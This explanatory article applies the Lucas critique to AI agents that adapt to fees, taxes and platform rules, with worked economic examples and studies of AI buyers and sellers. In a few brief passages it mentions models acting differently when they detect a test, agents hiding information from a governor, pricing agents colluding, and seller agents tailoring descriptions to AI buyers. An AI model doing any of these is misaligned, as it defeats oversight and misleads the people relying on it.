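# Governing populations of AI agents that adapt to the rules set for them

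## What is the Lucas critique, and why would it apply to AI agents?

The Lucas critique is the argument in economics that a relationship measured under one public policy may not hold under another. The American economist Robert Lucas gave it its best-known form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People and firms decide what to do partly based on the taxes, payments and penalties they face, so their behavior can change when these change. A government that uses a relationship measured under old taxes to set a new one can therefore miss its target by a wide margin, even if the measurement was accurate.

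The Lucas critique is relevant to AI because AI agents have begun to take part in markets. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that makes and carries out a plan from a general instruction. The plan may include buying, selling and bargaining. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks how far economists' models of people will predict the behaviour of these agents. The answer matters to any *governor*, meaning a state, an online platform or another AI system that sets rules for a population of agents. A *rule* is what a governor sets, such as a tax schedule, a fee or a sanction. An agent's *strategy* is how it turns what it observes into actions. *Adaptation* is any change in behaviour that a rule causes, whether the agent learns, its operator retrains it or another agent replaces it.

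### The argument in symbols

Thomas Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained the point with American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to gain ten yards, and a team still far short on the fourth usually punts, or kicks the ball away to the other side. Sargent described a season in which the Houston Oilers punted in 93 to 100 per cent of such cases. That record would be a good basis for forecasting what they will do on fourth down next Sunday. But if the league then announced that teams would have six downs, the forecast would fail, because a team would have two more attempts after the fourth and little reason to punt.

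Write x for what an agent does, s for the state it finds itself in (prices, income, the down and the distance), λ for the rule, and φ for the features of the agent and its surroundings that stay the same when the rule changes. Behaviour follows

x = f(s; λ, φ).

The analyst has records from a period when the rule was λ₀ and fits a curve to them. The result is

x = g(s), where g(s) = f(s; λ₀, φ).

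The rule does not appear in g because it never varied in the data. If the governor changes the rule from λ₀ to λ₁, behaviour becomes f(s; λ₁, φ), and the forecast is wrong by f(s; λ₁, φ) − f(s; λ₀, φ). More observations under λ₀ make g more precise but do not reduce this error.

Economists call g a reduced-form estimate, meaning that it measures a relation without explaining why agents behave as they do. The entries in φ are invariant parameters. Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), point out that infinitely many sets of underlying parameters can produce the same fitted relations, so nobody can work back from g to f and φ without outside knowledge of the agents.

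Lucas was criticizing the large statistical models that governments used in the 1960s and 1970s. He accepted that they forecast well a few quarters ahead. But forecasters kept them accurate by refitting the equations often and shifting the intercepts after a run of errors, and Lucas took these adjustments as a sign that the coefficients were drifting. In his view, good short-term forecasts were no evidence that the models could correctly simulate policies nobody had tried.

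### A tax credit for investment

Lucas's most concrete example is a tax credit that refunds firms a share of what they spend on equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated in 1967 how strongly investment responds to such tax changes, and their method assumed that firms expect every change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to steady the business cycle wants firms to think it is temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

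With a credit of Ψ, a firm pays 1 − Ψ for a machine priced at 1. If the machine depreciates at an annual rate δ, a share 1 − δ of it is left a year later. That remainder is worth what it would then cost to buy, which is the full price if the credit has lapsed and less if the credit is still available. A permanent credit lowers both the machine's cost and its later value, so the firm gains little by buying. If the credit is temporary, the firm buys at a discount and later holds an asset valued at the full price.

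Let q be the probability that the government introduces the credit next year if there is none now, and p the probability that it keeps a credit already in force. Lucas showed that switching the credit on raises the capital stock firms want by an amount proportional to

Ψ × [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)],

where r is the cost of capital. He used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. If credits are rare but permanent (q near 0, p near 1), the bracket equals r + δ, or 0.29. If they are frequent and always short-lived (q near 1, p near 0), it equals 2 + r − δ, or 1.99, which is about seven times as much. A more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, gives a ratio of about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected slower adjustment to shrink the ratio somewhat, and still thought the true effect might be several times the Hall–Jorgenson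 estimate.

The firms are identical in all these cases, and φ includes their technology, their customers' demand and their cost of capital. The probabilities p and q are part of the rule, and data from a period with one pair of values cannot show what firms would do under another pair.

The example that drew most attention was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand and produces more. Output then exceeds its trend by

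β × τ² / (σ² + τ²) × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where β measures how readily sellers shift production over time, τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. A government that tries to exploit the relation raises expected inflation along with actual inflation, which removes the effect. If it also makes inflation more erratic, σ² grows and the coefficient itself falls. Lucas and Sargent report that models of the late 1960s promised unemployment of 4 per cent in the United States at 4 per cent inflation. The inflationary 1970s brought the highest unemployment since the 1930s. The decade also had two oil shocks, so it was hardly a clean experiment, but the predicted trade-off did not appear.

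### Earlier statements, and the remedy

Lucas wrote that most of his essay was already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and that the founders of econometrics had anticipated his objections. One of those founders, Ragnar Frisch, wrote a memorandum in 1938, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, on Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle. Frisch thought the models were perhaps the most important recent advance in the field, but he complained that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that curves fitted to data were the same as the relations of economic theory.

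Trygve Haavelmo built on Frisch's memorandum in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). A driver on a flat, dry road can measure exactly how a car's speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That measurement is good enough for driving, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it fails as soon as some part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy. A relation has more autonomy if it would continue to hold under a larger class of possible structures.

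In one of Haavelmo's examples, the error reverses the sign of the predicted effect. Suppose banks raise the interest rate whenever they lend more than savers deposit, and suppose this excess lending pushes prices up. Prices and interest rates will then rise together in the records. A governor who relied on this pattern would expect a higher rate to raise prices, but in Haavelmo's model a rate set above its normal level lowers them. The pattern existed only because the banks were following a particular rule, and the governor could not have learned this by inspecting the fitted equation.

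In 1976 Lucas proposed treating public policy as a known rule rather than a series of unrelated decisions. If a governor follows a rule with parameters λ, the coefficients of the economic model become a function of λ, which the economist must estimate. Lucas and others soon went further and tried to estimate the invariant parameters themselves, namely people's preferences and the technology of production, and then to compute what agents with those preferences would do under each proposed rule. This gives the economist an estimate of f instead of g, which can in principle be used to evaluate a rule that has never been tried.

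This works only if agents understand the rule. Lucas saw no way to predict how people would respond to a government that changes course without announcement or pattern, and he concluded that policy makers must take citizens "into their confidence". Calling a parameter a preference also does not guarantee that it stays the same when policy changes. Lucas and Sargent treat whether it does as an empirical question, and say they would have doubted the importance of their own theoretical objections if the older models had kept stable coefficients.

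### Games, mechanisms and learning

Working out how agents will behave under a new rule requires some notion of where their behaviour settles. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. Lucas and Sargent use the word for an economy in which markets clear and agents act in their own interest at every moment, though such an economy can fluctuate a great deal. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from the outcome a governor wants and looks for a rule under which self-interested agents will produce it.

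In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a rule after considering how the followers will respond. Here the governor is the leader and picks the λ that maximises W(λ, f(s; λ, φ)), where W measures the governor's success. A governor who relies on the reduced-form estimate instead maximises W(λ, g(s)), and so treats the followers' behaviour as independent of λ. The Lucas critique concerns the difference between these two problems.

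Many AI agents acquire their strategies by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards and shift towards the actions that brought more reward. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) describes the method for economists as learning the value of different situations in an environment whose workings the learner only partly knows. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that computer scientists and economists use the same words differently. Computer scientists call a strategy a "policy". Their "model" describes how the environment moves from one state to the next and what rewards it gives, while an economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium.

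A tax on an agent's reward changes what the agent learns to do, so Lucas's premise holds for such agents almost by construction. His remedy is harder to apply to them. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning can settle on inferior strategies without any outward sign, and that small implementation details can decide whether training succeeds. Two agents with the same reward may then respond differently to the same tax because they trained differently, and calculating the best response would not predict what either agent does.

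The critique can apply even when agents are not perfectly rational. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) points out that a version of it applies to models that fix agents' beliefs from outside, since a change of policy should change those beliefs, and suggests modelling how agents learn. Work on simulated economies raises the same concern. *ADAGE* (2025) criticises simulations whose agents follow fixed behavioural rules and lets both the agents and their environment adapt. *LLM Economist* (2025), in which a planner sets taxes for language-model agents, names the Lucas critique as a problem to reduce.

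### What stays the same in an AI agent?

For people, economists usually place patience, dislike of risk and similar tastes in φ, on the assumption that a new tax leaves them alone. Language models have something that resembles tastes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a mathematical identity. A model that must answer with a single token (a word or part of one) gives each option i a score uᵢ and selects it with probability

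exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

This is the conditional logit formula, which economists have used since the 1970s to infer people's preferences from their choices. The scores can serve as utilities, and the study uses them to estimate each model's attitude to risk. The estimates differ by nearly a factor of four between model families, enough to change how a model ranks investment portfolios. An operator can replace one model with another in an afternoon. A governor who had calibrated a rule to the first model's attitude to risk would then be governing agents with a different attitude, even though the agents' owners and purpose had not changed.

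It is also unclear whether these numbers are invariant for a single model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that studies typically estimate preferences within one task, or elicit them without checking whether they explain behaviour in strategically different settings. That check is needed to address the Lucas critique. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the utilities researchers measure in language models and how the models behave when the prompt offers incentives. It reviews earlier work in which measured preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If a measured preference does not predict how a model responds to incentives, it is of little use for setting them.

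Wording adds a difficulty with no close parallel in Lucas's examples. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) cites supply-chain experiments in which the settings in the prompt and the model's provider could outweigh other influences on how the parties divided the gains from trade. It also cites experiments in which seemingly harmless changes in phrasing changed collusion among pricing agents. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) contrasts this sensitivity with economic models, which contain no natural language. If agents read the governor's rule as text, then the text is part of λ, and two notices announcing the same tax schedule could produce different behaviour.

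Then there are the operators, who have aims of their own and choose the agents' objectives to suit them. Hadfield and Koh recall an old result about bargaining: a person often does better by sending a representative who is less eager to reach agreement. Someone who hires a human has limited control over that representative's preferences. With an AI agent the choice is much freer, and Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling it as a game in which owners first select their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain. A new rule changes what the owners stand to gain, and so may change which reward functions they select. In symbols, with ω for the owners' aims,

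x = f(s; λ, φ(λ, ω)).

The agent's parameter that looked invariant now depends on the rule. An analyst can restore the argument by moving down a level and treating ω as invariant, along with physical facts such as the cost of computation. This is Haavelmo's point about degrees of autonomy, and it suggests that for many AI agents, the operator is more likely than the agent to have stable preferences. But operators are people and firms, so the difficulties Lucas described still apply to them.

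The critique is also stronger for AI agents because they can adapt faster. Macroeconomists have long had a partial answer to it, which *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) restates. If an intervention is small enough, the public may take a long time to learn that anything has changed, and the old estimates still work until then. That interval could be very short for agents that read the rule directly, or that operators retrain on recent results. Copying makes the problem worse. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent, working within and between firms, may make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out across the economy. The same reasoning applies to adaptation, because a way around a fee that works for one copy probably works for thousands.

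Some features of AI agents weaken the critique. An agent that has fixed weights and a fixed prompt and cannot see the rule does not adapt to it, so g continues to describe the agent until somebody retrains, re-prompts or replaces it. An operator can also write down an agent's objective and disclose it to the governor more precisely than any taxpayer could disclose their own. But training may not produce an agent that pursues the written objective. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract, and add that for current agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

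The largest advantage is that a governor can test agents before a rule takes effect. Lucas had to infer responses from the policies governments had happened to adopt. A governor with copies of the agents can run them under λ₁, λ₂ and a hundred other rules, and observe f where there is no historical data. Hadfield and Koh note that such experiments are cheap, run at large scale, and can use stakes similar to the real ones. Copying helps here too, because testing one copy provides information about all the others.

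Hadfield and Koh also assumed that agents could not tell a laboratory from the real world. This assumption no longer holds, because newer models quite often state during a test that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Tests of single agents can also mislead, because small differences in individual behaviour can grow once many agents respond to one another. Laboratory tests also leave out the operators, so a trial of today's agents under next year's tax can show how those agents would respond, but not which agents the operators would choose to run once they had to pay it.

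## How does an incentive set on today's behaviour stop working?

When a governor changes a fee or a tax, a forecast based on old behaviour can fail in four ways. Agents may do more or less of the taxed activity than forecast. They may avoid the charge in a way that was not worthwhile before. They may act early on the rule they expect next. The change may also draw some agents into the population and drive others out. All four can happen at once, and a governor who mistakes one for another will probably make the wrong correction.

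### Four kinds of adaptation

Most governors expect people to do less of something when its price rises. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in behaviour for a one per cent change in price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity for AI models just above one, so a 10 per cent price rise would cut use by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, though it found hobbyists and automated development pipelines very sensitive to cost. The average elasticity therefore depends on the mix of users.

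An elasticity is also reliable only near the prices at which it was measured. *PriceBench* (2026) tested language models as booking agents and found 21 that reliably preferred lower prices. A linear formula fitted ten of them best, a logarithmic one fitted another ten best, and the two tied on the last. A linear agent gives a $10 discount the same weight at $100 as at $800, while a logarithmic agent responds to the percentage discount. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of prices. For example, if an agent makes 9 calls to a service at a fee of 1 and 8 calls at a fee of 2, the line 10 − t and the curve 9 − log₂ t both fit exactly. But the line predicts that the agent will drop to 5 calls at a fee of 5, and the curve predicts that drop only at a fee of 16.

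Ways to avoid a charge are harder to foresee, because nobody uses them until the charge is high enough. In 2017 Philadelphia began to tax sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce, or about a dollar on a two-litre bottle. *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, a review of food and drink taxes, cites a comparison with Baltimore in which sales of taxed drinks fell by 1.3 billion ounces in Philadelphia and rose by 308.2 million ounces just outside it. Nearly a quarter of the apparent reduction had moved across the city line. Before the tax, few people had a reason to drive to shops outside the city for a bottle of soda. Simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning have also found ways to avoid tax.

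Corporate executives in the US acted on the 1993 tax rise before it took effect. *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000) followed several thousand of them from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income fell when the higher rates came in, and its short-run elasticity with respect to the share of income they kept after tax was above one. After a year the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero. Almost all of the response came from stock options, which let executives buy shares at a set price and choose when to do so. Executives exercised far more options in 1992, before the rise, and fewer in 1993. Those without options responded one-sixth as much.

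Such a shift makes year-to-year comparisons misleading. An executive who normally reports $1 million a year and brings $300,000 forward will report $1.3 million in 1992 and $700,000 in 1993. Income seems to fall by 46 per cent, although the two-year total has not changed.

Economists dispute how much of the 1992 surge came from the expected tax. *The Taxation of Executive Compensation* reproduced the 1993 result with different data, but found no similar shift around the two tax reforms of the 1980s and attributed much of the surge to rising share prices. Under either explanation, 1992 was an unusual year, so a governor who compared it with 1993 would overestimate the tax's lasting effect.

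AI agents can respond to announcements as well. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models play both sellers and customers. When Huang and Xiao announced that a pricing tool would take over setting extra fees, the sellers adopted the tool's approach in advance and the fees disappeared. Agents may also have a reason to hide information from a governor that they expect to keep updating its rule.

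A total can also change because new people arrive, even if everyone already in the population behaves as before. *Taxation and International Migration of Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2011) studied a Danish scheme, introduced in 1991, that let highly paid immigrants pay a flat 25 per cent tax for three years, when the ordinary top rate was 59 per cent. The scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners relative to foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify. The published version, *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, puts the elasticity of migration with respect to the share of income that foreigners keep at between 1.5 and 2. A forecast based on Danish tax records would have missed this response because the people who moved were not yet in the records.

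AI agents are easy to replace, and a fee tuned to one model may be much too high or too low for its successor. Demirer and colleagues document frequent turnover among the leading models, and the models in *PriceBench* differed widely in how strongly they responded to price.

Outside a laboratory it can be hard to tell which kind of adaptation is at work. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce them, and moderators restricted the few submitters who far exceeded it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools have put that limit in doubt, so arXiv introduced a new stopgap cap for all submitters in every field on 1 October 2026. Submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions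 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The monthly totals don't show whether prolific authors sent papers through their co-authors, new submitters arrived, or the cap held back a larger rise.

### A fee per call

Consider a platform with 100 agents that charges a fee t for each call to its service. In each period an agent chooses an amount of work w to maximise

10w − w²/2 − tw.

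The first unit of work is worth almost 10 to the agent, and each further unit is worth a little less. The agent stops when the next unit is worth no more than the fee t, so it does w = 10 − t units of work. The platform has tried fees of 1 and 2 and seen 9 and 8 calls per agent. It wants to reduce the total load to 500 units of work, or 5 per agent, so it extrapolates from these results and sets t = 5.

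But agents have another option. For a fixed cost of 12 per period, an agent can pack two units of work into one billed call. Each unit then costs t/2, and the agent does 10 − t/2 units. Its surplus is (10 − t)²/2 if it does not pack and (10 − t/2)²/2 − 12 if it does. Packing therefore pays when

5t − 3t²/8 > 12.

The left side is about 4.6 at a fee of 1 and 8.5 at a fee of 2, so no agent packs at the fees the platform has tried, and the platform's records contain no sign of the option. The left side passes 12 at a fee of about 3.14. At a fee of 5 it is 15.6, so every agent packs.

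| Situation | Fee | Work per agent | True load | Billed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| Observed | 2 | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Forecast | 5 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Actual, two units per call | 5 | 7.5 | 750 | 375 |
| Corrected fee, two units per call | 10 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Same fee, four units per call | 10 | 7.5 | 750 | 187.5 |

The platform's dashboard counts billed calls, so it shows 375, comfortably below the target, while the true load is 750. A platform that trusted the count might conclude that it had overshot and lower the fee, which would increase the load further. A fee of 3 would have worked better than 5, since agents would not have packed and the load would have been 700. Raising the fee from 3.1 to 3.2 crosses the threshold at which agents start packing, and the load rises from 690 to 840. The agents also spend a total of 1,200 on packing, which only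 reduces their bills.

A governor that knows about packing can use agents' aims and technology to calculate how they will respond, as Lucas recommended. With two units in each call, it needs 10 − t/2 = 5, so it sets t = 10. The load is then 500, as intended.

This success is fragile because each agent earns a surplus of only 0.5 at a fee of 10. If the fee were above about 10.2, or if packing cost 13 instead of 12, agents would stop working and the load would drop to zero. So the governor has to know that packing exists and quite precisely what it costs.

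Now suppose a new model can pack four units into a call at the same fixed cost. The effective fee falls to 2.5 per unit, each agent does 7.5 units, and the load returns to 750. Modelling the structure of agents' choices helps only while that structure stays the same. The governor reasoned correctly about incentives, but it had assumed that agents would always pack two units into a call.

The governor's fee may also have helped cause the change. At a fee of 10, moving from two units per call to four is worth 15.6 per period to each agent, so someone could make money by inventing a way to do it. At a fee of 1, no agent would pay 12 even to pack four. The governor also can't simply double the fee again unless every agent has upgraded, because at a fee of 20 the agents with the new model would do 5 units each, while those still packing two would shut down.

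Something similar happened with Copilot, the coding assistant of the software platform GitHub. GitHub (2025) announced that its coding agent would use exactly one "premium request" per session, regardless of how many files it changed or how complex the task was. GitHub also told users that in Copilot's agent mode, only the prompts they entered counted towards the bill, and the agent's follow-up steps were free. Users noticed this, and *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, a post on a personal blog, pointed out that asking for an analysis of 30 documents at once used a single request.

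The following year GitHub (2026) dropped the scheme. A quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and the company had been absorbing much of the difference. From June 2026 it charged for the tokens a model reads and writes. It is unclear how far the old fee encouraged long sessions, because agents were becoming capable of more work over the same period, and GitHub attributed the rising cost to the product becoming an agentic platform.

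Charging for tokens brings what the platform bills in line with what it pays for, so users no longer save much by packing work into one request. They can still adapt in other ways. In *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, Jacobs collected reactions from the first days. One developer got through a productive day on 161 credits, worth $1.61, by making small and deliberate changes, while another expected to move to a different service soon. These are anecdotes, but a governor should expect some users to cut back and others to leave.

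### Sellers who adapt to AI buyers

The same problem arises when a platform decides how AI agents will shop. It could, for instance, give its buying agents a calculator or require sellers to display a verified total price. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, November 2026) compared these two arrangements, first with the sellers' offers held fixed and then with offers chosen to suit the sellers.

Two sellers offer subscriptions with a monthly charge, a usage allowance, a possible credit and a set-up fee. Each seller adds a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and states its terms in one of three ways: directly, with the clauses in a different order, or in annual and per-100-unit quantities that the buyer has to convert. The wording never changes what the customer pays. Each seller has nine options, so the pair has 81 combinations. Ning ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as the buyer on every combination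 in 48 scenarios, with the two offers in both orders. The buyer could also decline both.

With the calculator, the model translates each contract into a formula, and a program works out the totals and selects the better offer. With disclosure, the model receives the correct totals and makes the choice itself. When all 81 combinations count equally, the calculator leads to the best choice 84.00 per cent of the time, against 68.57 per cent for disclosure, and leaves buyers about 5 units of simulated currency better off on average.

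Ning then used the buyers' recorded choices to calculate each seller's profit in every combination, and solved for a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of choices in which each seller, told its own part, has no reason to depart from it. Several such patterns can exist, so Ning reports the one that is worst for buyers. Buyers' net surplus is what the purchase is worth to them minus its price and a small computing cost. In that equilibrium, it is 53.06 with disclosure and 32.92 with the calculator, which reverses the earlier ranking.

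This happens because the calculator still makes mistakes that sellers can profit from. In one scenario the true totals were 166.8 and 288.0, but the model left out some of the charges and its formulas gave 129 and 162. The program compared these wrong totals correctly and selected an offer worth 60 to the buyer instead of one worth 121.2. Ning also held one seller at a markup of 4 with reordered clauses and varied the other seller's offer. At the same markup, the second seller made 17.73 by stating its terms directly and 28.23 by reordering them. With disclosure, its most profitable offer had no markup and plain terms. Ning proves that if a buyer always worked out the exact totals, sellers would never pay even a small cost to use complicated wording.

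A further comparison separates the effect of the buyers' choices from that of the sellers' offers. Ning solved for the sellers' behaviour on 32 scenarios and tested it on the other 16. The calculator scored 26.51 and disclosure 21.03 when sellers made the offers that suit them when buyers use calculators. When sellers made the offers that suit them under disclosure, the calculator scored 49.83 and disclosure 52.02. Most of the benefit of disclosure came from the better offers sellers would make, which would have helped buyers with either tool. A platform that compared the two tools on existing offers would have chosen the calculator.

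Giving the model more room to reason did not remove the difficulty. On a subset of 12 scenarios, the unaided model with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning made the best choice 86.93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the calculator. But the model's worst equilibrium still left buyers with −4.25, compared with 18.14 for the calculator.

Ning calculated the sellers' responses, so no seller in this study learned or adjusted anything. The size of the reversal is also uncertain. When Ning redrew the scenarios at random and solved the games again, the advantage of disclosure ranged from −13.32 to 33.77. The verified totals were free and always correct because the program that wrote the contracts supplied them, whereas a real platform would have to pay somebody to check them.

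Real sellers also have more than nine options. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI buyers choose between software tools that all cost the same, and see only a code name and a description of up to 300 characters for each. The sellers' agents can compete only through what they write, so a rule about prices would not affect how they compete. *Toolflation* reports that these agents tailor descriptions to AI buyers without being told to, which distorts the market.

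The sellers in Huang and Xiao's rental market do adjust. Six language-model sellers list cars at about $70 a day, below their cost of $80, and make up the difference with a refuelling charge and an add-on that customers must cancel in time. Half of the 200 renters receive an AI assistant that can cancel the add-on for them. Huang and Xiao ran each market twice, once with the sellers kept to their earlier behaviour and once with them free to respond. Across thirty markets, assistants that could act for their users saved them $13.7 a day when sellers could not respond and $8.7 when they could. The sellers who could respond raised their daily rates by $4.4 on average and cut the extra fees.

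Before running these markets, Huang and Xiao made a forecast of the kind Lucas's remedy calls for. They measured how renters and assistants behaved, put the measurements into a market of simple rule-following agents, and let sellers in that market follow their pricing tool. The forecast got the direction of the responses right but overstated their size. In the forecast, sellers raised the daily rate by $9.6, more than twice the actual increase, and users kept about two-fifths of their initial saving, rather than the two-thirds they actually kept. It also predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.6 a day more, but their spending rose by only $0.4 on average (confidence interval −$0.6 to $1.3).

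Measuring the buyers carefully could not make up for a wrong assumption about the sellers. When Huang and Xiao changed which models acted as sellers and who set the fees, people without assistants were worse off in some cases and saved money in others, depending on how much the sellers had been earning from fees when the assistants arrived.

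## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

Economists have tested the Lucas critique mostly on monetary policy, and for years they found little sign of it. The standard case is the United States around 1980, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates much more strongly when inflation rose. Lucas's argument implies that equations fitted to output and inflation before the change should fail after it, but several studies found such equations fairly stable.

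### What a test looks like

Economists often describe a central bank's behaviour with a Taylor rule,

i = aπ + by,

where i is the interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. John Taylor, who proposed the rule, estimated a at 0.81 for 1960–79 and 1.53 for 1987–97, while b rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

To look for the critique, an analyst takes a reduced-form equation, such as one that predicts inflation from past inflation and output, and fits it three times: to the years before the change, to the years after it, and to the whole period. Let RSS be the sum of squared errors, T the number of observations and k the number of coefficients. The Chow test uses

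F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (T − 2k)].

If behaviour did not change, one equation fits almost as well as two, and F is small.

An equation has *super exogeneity* if its coefficients stay the same when the process behind the policy variable changes. To test for it, the analyst first checks that the central bank's own equation changed, and then checks whether the equations for everyone else changed too. Passing the test gives limited assurance. The economists who defined the property in 1983 wrote that data can refute it for past changes, but that for all possible changes it "must remain a conjecture until refuted" (quoted in Vansteenberghe, 2026, *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*).

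### Small effects or weak tests?

Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested how often a Chow test would detect the critique in simulated economies where it applied by design. People in these economies looked ahead and recognised a new interest-rate rule as soon as it took effect. Each simulation ran for 240 quarters, and the rule changed halfway through. A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in about 5 per cent of stable economies. Across three forward-looking models and three historical changes of rule, the median detection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent.

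Rudebusch concluded that the coefficients had hardly moved. A simplified version of the model shows why. The effect of last period's output on this period's is

θ = [β(1 − μ) − cρ(a − 1)] / [1 − βμ + ρb],

where β is the persistence of output, μ is the weight of expected output, and c reflects how strongly output affects inflation. The rule's coefficients, a and b, appear only multiplied by ρ, which combines how strongly spending responds to interest rates with how far people look at expected rates instead of past ones. With moderate values ρ is 0.05, and moving from a weak rule (a = 1.1, b = 0.5) to a strong one (a = 2.5, b = 1) lowers θ only from 0.92 to 0.88. With extremely forward-looking people it falls from 0.65 to 0.37. In the full model, roughly doubling the sensitivity to interest rates raised the highest detection rate to 45 per cent. The critique therefore matters more when agents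 respond strongly to whatever the governor controls.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had attributed the same lack of evidence to a weak test. In a simulated business-cycle model the critique mattered a good deal, but the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Rudebusch objected that models of this type match real economic fluctuations poorly, and that Lindé had tested simple equations of little current interest. Stability tests had also found breaks in other models, including some built to survive a change of policy. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, by Estrella and Fuhrer, treats the critique as a testable hypothesis and finds that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better.

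In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) found a more specific fault in the tests. The Chow test is reliable only if the errors are about equally variable before and after the change. In their simulations, the new rule cut the standard deviation of the errors from 1.55 to 0.65 for inflation and from 1.79 to 0.88 for output. Correcting the test for this drop raised the share of breaks it detected from 9 to 45 per cent for inflation and from 3 to 17 per cent for output. With 150 quarters in each period, about twice as many as before, the corrected test detected 78 per cent of the breaks in the inflation equation.

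The two studies also simulated different changes. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, and expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so the simulations used a coefficient on inflation of 1.1 instead of Taylor's early estimate of 0.81. Lubik and Surico kept a weak early rule, with a coefficient of 0.4. When they simulated a change between two strong rules, the corrected detection rate for inflation was only 23 per cent. The effect therefore seems modest when both rules keep the economy stable, and much larger when the change moves the economy from one kind of equilibrium to another.

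In US data from 1960 to 2005, Lubik and Surico found no break in output or inflation with the ordinary test, but found breaks in both with the corrected one. They date the break in the Federal Reserve's rule to 1980, the break in inflation to 1981 and the break in output to 1983. This is the order the critique implies, although much else changed in the early 1980s. Smaller economic shocks could also explain the calmer economy, but in the simulations they did not reproduce the fall in the persistence of inflation.

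*An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2008) concentrates on shifts in averages because changes that leave the average the same are relatively hard to detect. If AI agents became twice as sensitive to a fee while their average use stayed the same, a governor could easily miss the change.

### The flattened Phillips curve

The Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or output, has become flatter in the data. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), as summarised by Vansteenberghe, attribute this to central banks getting better at stabilising inflation. If they are right, the flattening is an example of the effect the Lucas critique describes, from the same period in which formal tests failed to find it.

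A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose inflation, measured relative to expectations, equals 0.5y + u, where u is a cost shock such as a rise in oil prices. Demand shocks d would move output one for one, but the central bank cancels a share s of them. It also lets output fall by 0.5 for each unit of u, so

y = (1 − s)d − 0.5u.

If d has a variance of 4, u has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, an analyst who fits a line to inflation and output will find a slope of

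0.5 − 0.5 / [4(1 − s)² + 0.25].

The slope is 0.38 if the bank cancels no demand shocks, 0.10 if it cancels half of them, and slightly negative if it cancels 60 per cent. Demand shocks move output and inflation in the same direction. As the bank cancels more of them, more of the variation in the data comes from cost shocks, which move output and inflation in opposite directions.

Sellers in this example set prices the same way throughout, so the measured relation can disappear without any adaptation. The same could happen to a platform that raises its fee whenever traffic surges. Its records would show few outages during surges, and a manager who concluded that surges were harmless might abolish the fee that was preventing the outages.

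### Changes too small to notice

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when a governor can safely use a model fitted under the old rule. In their theoretical economy, the central bank switches between two regimes. One has low money growth and lasts 30 years on average, and the other has high money growth and lasts 10. People cannot see which regime the bank is following, so they update the probability of each using only the growth of the money supply.

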